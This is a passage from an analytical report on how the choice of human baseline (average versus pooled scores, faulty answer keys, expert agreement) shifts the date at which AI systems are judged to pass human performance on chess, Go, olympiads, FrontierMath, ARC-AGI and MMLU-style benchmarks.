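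Starting from a stronger player shortens the span by about half. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the yearly winners of a Swedish rating list for chess programs on ordinary computers. The list begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1631, a little above AI Impacts' average player, and a program had passed the top humans by 2005, 21 years later. Laboratory machines were stronger, though. Belle, built at Bell Labs, played at master strength, around 2200, by 1983. Rybka came 23 years later, so AI took about as long to get from master to world-best as from beginner to master.

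The average gain on the Swedish list was about 58 points a year, so changing the human baseline by 100 points shifts the crossing date by almost two years. On Codeforces in late 2024, a 100-point change shifted the date by less than two weeks.

According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), programs passed beginners before 1987 and the best humans in 2017, more than 30 years later. The 2017 date is inferred from two sets of games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May, and a version from October then beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which is a lead of about 360 points by the Elo formula. The October version was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless he was more than 360 points stronger than the May version, which would then have been expected to win no more than 11% of games against him.

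Grace gives no date for when Go programs matched a strong amateur. Programs held high amateur ranks on public Go servers by the early 2010s, and starting from that point would cut the span from over 30 years to well under ten. Go programs spent most of their history below the level of a good club player, so the choice of starting point matters even more in Go than in chess.

### Medals at the olympiads

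A medal depends on a contestant's rank. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives medals to about half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1:2:3, so roughly one in twelve wins gold. Organisers set the score needed for each medal after marking, and it varies with the difficulty of the paper and the strength of that year's field. The contestants are already the best few school students from each country.

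| Year | AI score out of 42 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | Silver, one point below the gold line of 29 |
| 2025 | 35 | Gold, exactly on the line of 35 |
| 2026 | 42, by the companies' own account | Level with the best 7 of 666 contestants |

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 missed gold by one point. A slightly harder exam could have lowered the gold cutoff and put the gold crossing a year earlier. But the systems worked under much easier conditions than contestants do. Margondai and colleagues point out that experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and that the systems ran for days. The certified 2025 result came from a system that worked in ordinary language within the human time limit, so 2025 is a better date for the crossing, whichever threshold is used.

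The 2026 claims come from two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote. Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) reports RedNote's statement that its model worked without human help and that the olympiad's organisers marked the solutions. If the claims hold up, AI took two years to go from silver to the maximum score. No later system can score higher, and the exam cannot show whether AI is level with the seven contestants who had perfect scores or far ahead of them.

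At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the equivalent contest for programming, the gold line has moved by almost 80 points in a year.

| Year | Gold line out of 600 | AI in the contest | AI on the same problems later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 360 | 213 (OpenAI's o1-ioi, 49th percentile) | 395.64 (o3) |
| 2025 | 438.3 | Sixth, against 330 people (OpenAI) | 502 (Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC) |
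| 2026 | 361.12 | 535.4 (a Nemotron system) | none |

A score of 400 would have won gold in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025. Points are easier to earn on some papers than on others, so the higher gold line in 2025 does not mean that year's medallists were better. A forecaster who used the 2024 line of 360 to predict when AI would reach gold would have had too low a threshold for 2025.

AI's first gold-level score on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) has three possible dates. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, just above the gold line, if it had been allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. In February 2025, the company reported that o3 scored 395.64 under the 50-submission limit, but on problems that were already public. The first gold-level result in a current contest came in August 2025.

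AI took another year to outscore the best human contestant. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the Nemotron system scored 535.4 in 2026 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The top human score was 498.27, which Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms. To Ginsburg's knowledge, no AI system had outscored the best contestant on an IOI problem set before. AI therefore went from just below the median contestant to above the winner in less than two years.

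### The 2025 ICPC finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) ranks university teams of three. Its gold medals go to a fixed number of teams, normally the top four, so a team's medal depends on how the other teams do.

At the September 2025 ICPC World Finals, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that no university team solved Problem C, so the best team solved at most 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved Problem C and finished at gold-medal level. Whether the baseline is the median team, the medal line or the best team, AI had therefore passed it by September 2025. Earlier systems may already have passed the median team, but these results can't show when.

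The Decoder reports that GPT-5, one of several models in OpenAI's entry, solved 11 of the problems. GPT-5 had been publicly available since August, so even without the unreleased model, AI had solved at least as many problems as the best team.

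## Average scores against pooled scores

A pooled score combines people or teams who worked separately, and counts a problem as solved if at least one of them solved it. This differs from a team score in the ICPC, a programming contest, where three people work together and get one score. A group's pooled score is never lower than its average and is often far higher. On FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles, the choice between average and pooled scores moves the crossing date by months, in one case from February 2026 to some time after September 2026.

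### How much pooling adds

If person i solves a problem with probability p_i, they fail with probability 1 − p_i. When n people work independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, so

P(at least one solves it) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If eight people each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. For twenty such people it is 88%. The average is 10% in both cases, so a pooled score is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were pooled.

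The formula assumes that people's failures are independent. In practice, people tend to get stuck on the same problems, which reduces the gain from pooling. The table shows four ways eight people could each average 10%.

| What each person can solve | Pooled score of the eight |
|---|---|
| Any problem, with a 10% chance | 57% |
| A fifth of the problems, the same for everyone, with a 50% chance | 20% |
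| The same tenth of the problems as everyone else, every time | 10% |
| A different tenth of the problems from everyone else, every time | 80% |

The last row describes specialists whose skills do not overlap. Pooling helps them more than the formula predicts.

Repeated runs of a single AI model can fail on many of the same problems. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports the results of running OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. One run solved 29% of the problems. If each run had an independent 29% chance of solving each problem, eight runs together would have solved about 94%. Instead they solved 43%, and all 32 runs together solved 46%. GPT-5 then made another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems and solved none of them.

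### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath has about 300 original problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that even Fields Medalists find hard. To measure human performance, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in 2025 for about forty people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and specialists with graduate training. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

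The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 22%, which is above the average score but below the pooled score. Each team solved between three and six problems, o4-mini solved five, and the teams solved eight between them, including all five that o4-mini solved. If each of the eight teams had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, they would have solved about 81% between them, so they must have got stuck on many of the same problems.

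All these figures are rough. One problem is worth more than four percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval around the pooled score runs from about 15% to 54%. Even the 19% is a score for groups, since four or five people had already combined their work. A typical participant working alone would probably have scored lower. (The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab files the 35% under a "committee" of experts.)

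Epoch AI thinks the average is too low and the pooled score too high. None of the eight teams had a specialist in each of the four advanced fields (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory), and a better-balanced team would probably have beaten the 19% average. The pooled score gives humans up to eight attempts at a problem, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI therefore puts human performance on the competition problems at about 20% to 30%.

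The competition was also harder than the full benchmark, because 70% of its problems were research-level, compared with 40% in FrontierMath. Epoch AI calculated the human scores separately for undergraduate, graduate and research-level problems, then weighted them by the full benchmark's mix of 20%, 40% and 40%. This raised the average to about 30% and the pooled score to about 52%, and Epoch AI based its suggested baseline of 30% to 50% on these figures. The rise is large because the teams did much better on the easier problems. If they did equally well on the undergraduate and graduate problems, the averages before and after weighting imply that a typical team solved about 45% of those and 8% of the research-level ones.

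Epoch AI doubts its own adjustment because the same weighting predicts a score of 37% for o4-mini on the full benchmark, and the model scored only 19% when tested. The competition's undergraduate and graduate problems may have been easy even for their level. If the weighting inflates human scores by the same factor, the human scores of 30% and 52% should fall to about 15% and 27%.

People and models may not benefit equally from easy problems, though, and the time limit probably held the teams back. A team that worked on one problem at a time would have had less than 12 minutes for each, while participants surveyed afterwards said they had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite. The range of 30% to 50% is a reasonable guess, but the competition does not rule out a baseline well below it.

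The next table compares the four published human figures with AI models' scores from single runs on the full benchmark. All the AI scores come from Epoch AI's own tests.

| Human baseline | Score | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | April 2025 (o4-mini, level at 19%) |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | Between 17 October 2025 and March 2026 |
| Pooled teams | 35% | Between 17 October 2025 and March 2026 |
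| Pooled teams, reweighted | 52% | After March 2026 |

As of 17 October 2025, the best single run Epoch AI had seen scored 29%, one point below the bottom of its suggested range. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That score is above the 30% and 35% baselines, though an earlier model may have passed them first. It is two points below the 52% baseline, which AI passed later in 2026. Epoch AI had expected AI to pass its whole range unambiguously by the end of 2025, which was a few months too optimistic for the top of the range.

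OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems used in this test. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on those and 42% on the problems whose solutions Epoch AI keeps private. The gap could be due to chance, and even 42% is above 35%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, which makes later scores harder to compare with the human ones.

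The baselines of 19% and 52% therefore give dates at least 11 months apart. If the human scores should be lowered to 15% and 27%, AI had passed both by October 2025.

### ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI is meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

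People often quote two human scores for version 1, about 77% for online crowd workers and about 98% for a panel. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) has the most thorough data. It tested 1,729 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on the public puzzles, which are split into an easier training set and a harder evaluation set. Most workers attempted five puzzles, and each puzzle was given to ten to twelve people on average. Workers had three tries at each puzzle, and the study recorded the score after each try.

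| Tries allowed | Average, training set | Average, evaluation set | Solved by at least one worker, evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The familiar 77% is close to the 76.2% that workers averaged on the easier set with three tries. AI systems get two tries, and ARC Prize scores them on hidden puzzles that resemble the evaluation set, so 60.2% is the better comparison. When version 2 came out, ARC Prize (2025) gave the human average on version 1 as 64.2%. A note under its table says that all scores are based on two tries, but 64.2% matches LeGris and colleagues' figure for three tries.

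Motivation also affects the average. About 17% of the workers given evaluation puzzles solved none of the ones they saw, while 34% solved all of theirs. A quarter left before finishing. The three-try average falls to 55.9% if everyone who left is assumed to have failed the remaining puzzles, and rises to 68.9% if they are assumed to have solved them all.

The 98% could have more than one origin. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two early testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. But ARC Prize's table describes the 98% as the share of public puzzles that at least two people solved. The figure may instead be LeGris and colleagues' 97.8%, the share of puzzles that at least one worker solved in two tries. An AI system that scores 98% has matched one gifted person if the first explanation is right, but the combined best efforts of about ten crowd workers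 if the last one is.

AI passed every version of the human average in December 2024. The best entry in that year's ARC Prize competition scored 55.5%. In December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle. Any baseline from 56% to 88% therefore gives the same date, so the uncertainty about dropouts has almost no effect on it.

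o3 passed 77% only in its expensive run, which scored 88%, while the cheaper run scored 75.7%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it excludes the 88% result. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, below even the 60.2% average. Someone who counted only publicly available models would have to date the crossing after April 2025.

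Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, available by March 2026, was the first model to score 98%, and ARC Prize verified the result. AI therefore took a little over a year to get from the average worker's score to the panel's. The frontier score rose only ten points in that time, from 88% to 98%, so each point added to the baseline near the top delayed the date by about six weeks.

### ARC-AGI-2

The average and pooled figures are further apart on version 2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025. ARC Prize reports a score of 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for the panel. Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 people for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The participants made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, and 62% of those attempts succeeded.

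That average probably understates what the same people could do with more effort. An "attempt" was any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds, so someone who glanced at a hard puzzle and moved on counted as failing it. Participants also had a reason to skip hard puzzles, because their time was limited and an easy puzzle paid the same $5.

The panel's 100% follows from how ARC Prize chose the puzzles. It tested them on people first, and the sets used to score AI contain only puzzles that at least two people had at least partly solved in their first two tries. The panel therefore could not have scored much below 100% on these sets. The same kind of selection inflated the validators' score on GPQA Diamond. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) mentions a collection of very difficult puzzles that did not meet this requirement and could form the basis of a harder benchmark.

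The rule admits some puzzles that most people cannot solve. If each of n people has a chance p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them do is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

About nine or ten people attempted each puzzle. With ten people and p = 0.6, the formula gives 99.8%, so a group of people who average 60% would be expected to pass nearly every puzzle of typical difficulty. With p = 0.1, it gives 26%, so the panel would be credited, by luck, with about a quarter of the puzzles that only one person in ten can solve.

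No member of the panel scored 100% on the benchmark. The average participant saw about 33 test grids, while each scoring set has 120 puzzles, many with more than one grid. The panel's score combines different people's successes on different puzzles.

Chollet and colleagues also report two higher averages. People solved 66% of the grids they attempted, and the average success rate per puzzle was 75%. Both figures probably include the easier training puzzles. For the puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score AI, the paper's chart of solver counts suggests that just under five of the nine or ten people solved a typical puzzle, so the average may be closer to 50%.

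| Human baseline | Score | First AI result to reach it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough average on the scored puzzles | about 50% | Poetiq's system, about 54% | December 2025 |
| ARC Prize's average test-taker | 60% | Johan Land's solver, 72.9% | February 2026 |
| Average over all recorded attempts | 62% | Johan Land's solver, 72.9% | February 2026 |
| Average over attempted grids | 66% | Johan Land's solver, 72.9% | February 2026 |
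| Average taken puzzle by puzzle | 75% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, about 85% | February 2026 |
| Panel | 100% | None by September 2026 | Open |

The best verified score at the end of 2025 was about 54%, from a system that the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that Land's solver scored 72.9%, a result ARC Prize announced on 3 February. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% later that month. The five averages in the table are up to 25 points apart, but AI scores passed all of them within about three months.

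Only the panel's 100% baseline changes the date by much. OpenAI's September 2026 results table for GPT-6 Astra lists a best score of 95.0%, equivalent to missing six of 120 puzzles. By then, AI had been above the average test-taker for seven months without matching the panel. The last few points may also be unreachable for reasons that have little to do with ability. Some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous, which is partly why ARC Prize allows two tries, and a good solver can guess wrong both times.

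Mentioning only one of these baselines can mislead readers about how AI compares with people. Land's solver scored 72.9%, 13 points above the average test-taker, but he compares it only with the panel's 100% and correctly concludes that the benchmark still has substantial room for improvement. Margondai and colleagues write that at the end of 2025 the best verified commercial systems were still "far below the human baseline" on ARC-AGI-2. Those systems were far below the panel, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 52.9%, was only seven points below the average test-taker.

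The crossings on both versions may have come earlier than they would have on unfamiliar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving version 2 puzzles, used the numbers that stand for colours in ARC's data files, although its instructions didn't mention them. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles. Most of the human participants presumably had not practised on ARC puzzles.

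### ARC-AGI-3

Version 3, the set of games without instructions, rewards players who need few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level's score is

S = (h / a)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that needs 100 gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. A level the system does not finish scores zero. Later levels count for more within each game, and the total score is the average over all games.

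About ten members of the public tried each game. In April 2026, the foundation moved the baseline from the second-best player to the median one because the old baseline rewarded luck, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which path was shortest, so one person's lucky guess could set a standard that careful play would not reach.

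The effect of the change depends on how close a system is to human efficiency. For example, the second-best player might finish a level in 10 actions and the median player in 14.

| Actions the AI needs | Score against the second-best player | Score against the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 28 | 13% | 25% |
| 14 | 51% | 100% |

ARC Prize says the rescoring raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The gain must have been smaller for most of the leading models, since their rescored results from the March 2026 launch ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%. The change could determine whether a system that plays like the median person gets about half marks or is said to perform at human level.

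Under ARC Prize's stated rule, changing the baseline from the second-best result to the median makes no difference on levels that only two or three people finished. The median of three results is the second-best, and so is the "median" of two, because ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two when the number of finishers is even. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight.

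The higher limit of 115% per level, part of the same update, lets very efficient play on one level make up for a poor result on another. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.) A system can therefore score 100% overall without matching the median human on every level, although ARC Prize still describes a total of 100% that way. In a five-level game, a system that earned 115% on the first four levels could take almost 20% more actions than the median human on the last one and still get 100% for the game.

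ARC Prize's description of the games as "100% solvable by humans" is again a pooled figure, because it requires only two people to finish each game. In ARC Prize's data for the public games, players finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. In one game every player finished, but in another only two of 14 did. The private games, on which ARC Prize scores AI, are harder. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%, since unfinished levels earn nothing and the median counts only those who finished.

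In September 2026, ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% on a setup that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory of the game. Both scores are below 100% but probably above what the average participant would have scored.

### TasteVal's best expert

*TasteVal*, the test of judgement in designing AI experiments, uses the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as its baseline. This resembles pooling, because one expert's success is enough however badly the others did. With 24 experts and eight tasks, three attempts per task would be typical. If experts' results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the better of two about 0.56.

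The benchmark measures how much computing time a researcher's experiments need. If the best expert reaches a result after 40 hours on a graphics processor and an AI model reaches it after 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it beats the best-expert baseline. The earlier Opus 4.8 has a multiplier of 0.84, below the baseline, although its interval extends well above 1.

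A more typical expert would be easier to beat. *TasteVal* estimates that the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. If a typical expert were half as efficient as the best one, AI would have passed the typical expert about three months earlier, and Opus 4.8 would probably have been better than the typical expert.

*TasteVal* already favours the humans in one respect, because it compares the best human attempt with the average of six runs of each AI model. Using each model's best run instead would raise its result and could move the crossing earlier. But the tasks favour the models in some ways, because they have a clear and quick measure of success that real research often lacks.

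### When to pool

A pooled score is the right measure of what people can do. If an AI system fails a problem that nobody has solved, the problem may be impossible or the answer key wrong, but if two ordinary people solved it independently, the failure is evidence of a weakness in the system. ARC Prize wants to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and an average human score of 60% doesn't show whether 40% of the puzzles are beyond people or different people failed different puzzles.

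Pooling also makes sense when knowledge is spread across many people. FrontierMath's topics range from number theory to differential geometry, and no mathematician knows the latest work in all of them. A university would give a hard topology problem to a topologist. A single AI model is trained on material from every field, so comparing it with one mathematician, or with a team that lacks a topologist, partly measures breadth of knowledge.

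But the eight FrontierMath teams could give eight different answers to a problem, and the pooled score counts it as solved if any one of them is right. Someone who hired all eight would match that score only if they picked the right answer every time there was one, and the score leaves out the cost of the other seven teams. It also rises as more teams join, so an organiser could delay the date at which AI passes it by inviting more of them.

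Giving the AI as many attempts as the humans removes part of this advantage. By October 2025, eight runs of GPT-5 had together solved 43% of FrontierMath, and eight runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web as the human teams did, had solved 45%. Both scores are above the human teams' pooled 35% but below the reweighted 52%. No single run had yet scored more than 29%. All 127 runs that Epoch AI had collected from various models had together solved 57%, more than any human figure from the competition. Whether AI had passed the pooled human baseline by then therefore depends on how many runs are compared with the eight teams.

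## Wrong answer keys and disagreement among experts

Epoch AI scored the eight FrontierMath teams, and the AI models it compared them with, using an answer key later found to have errors in a large share of the problems. This is an extreme case of a common fault called label noise, which means wrong, ambiguous or disputed entries in a key. Because of label noise, people and machines can lose points for correct answers. The crossing date moves only if the two sides lose different amounts, which happens when researchers correct a key but re-score only the machines, or when a machine has learned the key's wrong answers.

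### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose a share e of the entries in a key is wrong. Someone with true accuracy a scores about a on the questions with sound entries, and matches a wrong entry with probability m. The expected score is

S = a(1 − e) + em

With a = 0.95, e = 0.08 and m = 0.1, this gives 0.874 + 0.008, or about 0.88. An expert who can answer 95% of the questions correctly will therefore set a human baseline of about 88%.

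The chance m that a person's answer matches a wrong entry in the key is usually small for a careful person, who would have to make the same mistake as the key. It is larger on vague questions, where the key may hold one of several defensible answers. A blind guess among four options matches a wrong entry a quarter of the time. When the answer is a long number or a formula, m is close to zero.

Setting a = 1 gives the measured ceiling, the score a fully competent answerer could expect. Here it is 1 − e + em, or 92.8%.

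Now suppose somebody corrects the key, and a new machine scores 90% on the corrected version. The expert would score 95% on that version, but the machine appears to have passed the expert if its score is compared with the old human baseline of 88%. That baseline is 6.8 points too low, so by the slope rule the crossing date is almost three months too early if the frontier gains 30 points a year, and 27 months too early if it gains three.

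A score of 90% on the uncorrected key would mean something else. If the machine matches wrong entries as rarely as the expert does, its true accuracy is (0.90 − 0.008) / 0.92, or 97%, and it really has passed. When one key marks both the machine (M) and the human (H), the gap between their scores is

S_M − S_H = (1 − e)(a_M − a_H) + e(m_M − m_H)

If the AI and the humans match wrong entries equally often, the last term is zero. The errors then shrink the gap a little but cannot change who is ahead, so the crossing date stays the same. A benchmark with many mistakes can still give the correct crossing date, as long as all scores use the same version of the key.

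### Machines that learn the key's mistakes

The last term matters when a machine has picked up the key's habits. The table keeps the error rate at 8%.

| Answerer | True accuracy | Matches wrong entries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 10% | 88.2% |
| Machine that has not learned the key's habits | 93% | 10% | 86.4% |
| The same machine after learning some of them | 93% | 60% | 90.4% |
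| Perfect answerer | 100% | 10% | 92.8% |
| Perfect answerer that has memorised the key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the machine is two points less accurate than the expert but scores two points higher. A machine could gain at most 7.2 points over the expert by matching every wrong entry in the answer key, enough to hide a true deficit of just under eight points. A score above the measured ceiling is therefore a reason to check whether the machine had access to the answers or whether the estimated error rate is too high.

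Some models learn to match the answer key even where people would disagree with it. Many photographs in ImageNet, the image-labelling benchmark, show several objects, but the key names only one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly a third of these photographs, human annotators would choose a different main object from the one in the key. Models still predicted the key's label for them with high accuracy. A person who sees a photograph of a wedding party in front of a fence has no reason to answer "picket fence", but a model trained on a million labels from the same process can learn when that is the label in the key.

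*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) tested whether quirks in ImageNet's answer key had inflated measured progress. Its researchers collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images, with five people judging each proposed label. They combined the judgements with a method that estimates each person's error rate, and dropped the 3,163 images left with no label. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones, so the models had learned some of the old key's quirks. But at least one model also agreed with the new labels more often than the old key did, so it had become more reliable than that key.

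### When experts disagree

A wrong entry in an answer key can in principle be corrected, but some questions have no agreed answer, because competent people weigh the evidence differently or the question leaves out something they need. Benchmark makers sometimes report how often experts agree on such questions, and the agreement rate is then treated as human performance. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab does this for PRBench Finance, a test of professional reasoning about finance. Its table of human baselines lists 79.6% for a committee of experts, with the note "Agreement between human experts".

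Agreement and accuracy are different quantities. Suppose two experts make yes-or-no judgements, and each is right with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 79.6% between two experts corresponds to an accuracy of about 88% for each. A machine that is 85% accurate would pass the published baseline and still be less accurate than either expert. On a benchmark where the best models gain 30 points a year, using agreement as the baseline would date the crossing about three and a half months too early.

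A human baseline measured by agreement among experts can also be too high. Experts who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistakes, in which case they agree with each other more often than they are right.

When questions have no right answer, agreement between experts is an even stranger baseline. Suppose that on each question 88 of every 100 experts would give one verdict and 12 the other. Two experts picked at random would agree 79% of the time, but a machine that always gives the majority verdict would agree with a random expert 88% of the time. The machine scores higher because it never gives the minority verdict. That may be useful in a financial adviser, but it is weak evidence that the machine reasons better than the experts.

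### MMLU

MMLU has had the most systematic audit. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts review 100 random questions from every subject, 5,700 in all. The experts checked whether each question and its options were clearly worded, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. Where they could, they traced the question to its original source.

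More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. Because the subjects differ in size, Gema and colleagues estimate a lower rate, 6.49%, for the whole benchmark. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the checked questions. The rate was more than 20% in logical fallacies and college chemistry, and more than 10% in professional law, business ethics, formal logic and human aging.

Many errors came from copying. In college chemistry, a question that ran over several lines in its source could lose its last option, and part of the question text would appear as the first option. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that candidates never see. Other faults are closer to honest disagreement. A question about how corrupt people thought Ethiopia's political parties were in 2013 has different answers in two reputable sources. The answers to the law questions are based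 on American law, but the questions don't mention this.

The auditors did not always agree with each other either. Three of them judged whether questions had errors, and their agreement on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.64 for human sexuality. The 6.49% error estimate is therefore more reliable for some subjects than for others.

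Removing the faulty questions changes model scores substantially in the subjects that have the most of them. In virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 60% to 91%, and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 57% to 93%, moving from 16th place to a tie for first. The formula can roughly account for Claude's 60% on the full set, in which 57% of the questions were faulty. Sound questions would contribute 0.91 × 0.43, or 39 points, so the other 21 must have come from faulty ones, which implies that Claude matched their keys about 37% of the time. Some of those questions were merely unclear, and a good guess could find the intended answer. In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues take as possible evidence of memorisation.

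A few of the reported changes must have a cause other than errors in the answer key. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% after the faulty questions were removed, a larger drop than any plausible number of such errors could cause. Refusals or badly formatted answers are a more likely explanation.

The audit re-scored models but not MMLU's two human figures. The crowd workers' 34.5% needs almost no correction because they were close to guessing, and wrong answer keys barely change a guesser's score. With m = 0.25, their true accuracy would be about 35%, still well below GPT-3's 43.9%, so the date at which AI passed them remains September 2020.

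The 89.8% estimate for experts rests largely on results from real exams, which have their own, presumably better, answer keys. Errors in MMLU's key therefore did not lower the estimate, but they did lower every machine score compared with it. A person with a true accuracy of 89.8% would score about 0.898 × 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.1, or 85%, on MMLU with its existing key. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. With the expert estimate adjusted in this way, AI may have passed it 18 months before September 2024, when o1-preview made the first clear single-attempt crossing of the unadjusted figure.

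The case for March 2023 depends on how often GPT-4 gave the same answer as the key when the key was wrong. If it did so 10% of the time, its true accuracy was about 92%, above the estimate for human experts. If it did so 37% of the time, the rate inferred for Claude in virology, its true accuracy was 89.8%, equal to the estimate. Since the estimate is partly guesswork, the safest reading is that March 2023 is as defensible a date as September 2024. MMLU's errors make the score too low for a system that has not learned them, although Margondai and colleagues list them among the reasons to discount AI's reported gains.

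### GPQA Diamond

Estimates of the faulty share of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions range from under 4% to about 10%. The benchmark directory LabIndex reports that Epoch AI puts the share of possibly invalid questions at about 8% and considers at least 90% of the benchmark valid. Elsewhere it gives Epoch AI's range as 5% to 10%, with a maximum achievable score of about 95%. The seven answers that the FindTheFlaws specialists disputed amount to 3.5% of the questions. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned summary of an audit of GPQA and two other benchmarks, puts the faulty share at up to 12% and attributes a ceiling of 92% to 93% on Diamond to bad questions. The summary is weak evidence, and the best score is already above that ceiling.

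That score is the 96.3% that Artificial Analysis lists for GPT-6 Astra, which means it missed about seven questions. If 8% of the subset, or 16 questions, were invalid, Astra must have matched the key on at least nine of them. Random guessing among four options would match nine or more of the 16 less than once in a hundred tries. Either fewer questions are invalid, or their intended answers are easier to find than by random guessing, or Astra has learned some of the key's mistakes, which is plausible because the questions have been public since 2023. If only seven entries in the key are wrong, the ceiling would be 96.5% or slightly higher, and Astra's score would need no special explanation.

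There seems to be no re-scored human figure for Diamond, so writers still compare new AI scores with human answers marked on the original key. If the answer key has an 8% error rate, the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's recruited specialists is about five points too low. Raising it to 75% does not change the crossing date, because o1's uncorrected score of 77.3%, announced in September 2024, is still higher.

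The validators' 81.2% needs different treatment because a question with a wrong key usually entered the subset only when specialists had chosen the same wrong answer. The validators therefore matched the wrong key on a high share of these questions, and correcting it could lower their score as easily as raise it. The December 2024 crossing still appears to hold. Even if they had matched wrong entries only 10% of the time, their corrected score would be 87.4%, just below the 87.7% OpenAI announced for o3.

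### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions that specialists in many fields wrote to remain difficult as AI systems improve. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in it while testing its agents. It then had experts in biology and chemistry check the answers and explanations with the agents' help. FutureHouse found that 29% of the text-only biology and chemistry questions, give or take 3.7 points, had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research.

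An answer that conflicts with published research may still be correct, since published papers are sometimes wrong. FutureHouse also had an interest in finding errors, because its agents lose points when the key is wrong. But even if only half of the disputed answers were wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 85% in those subjects.

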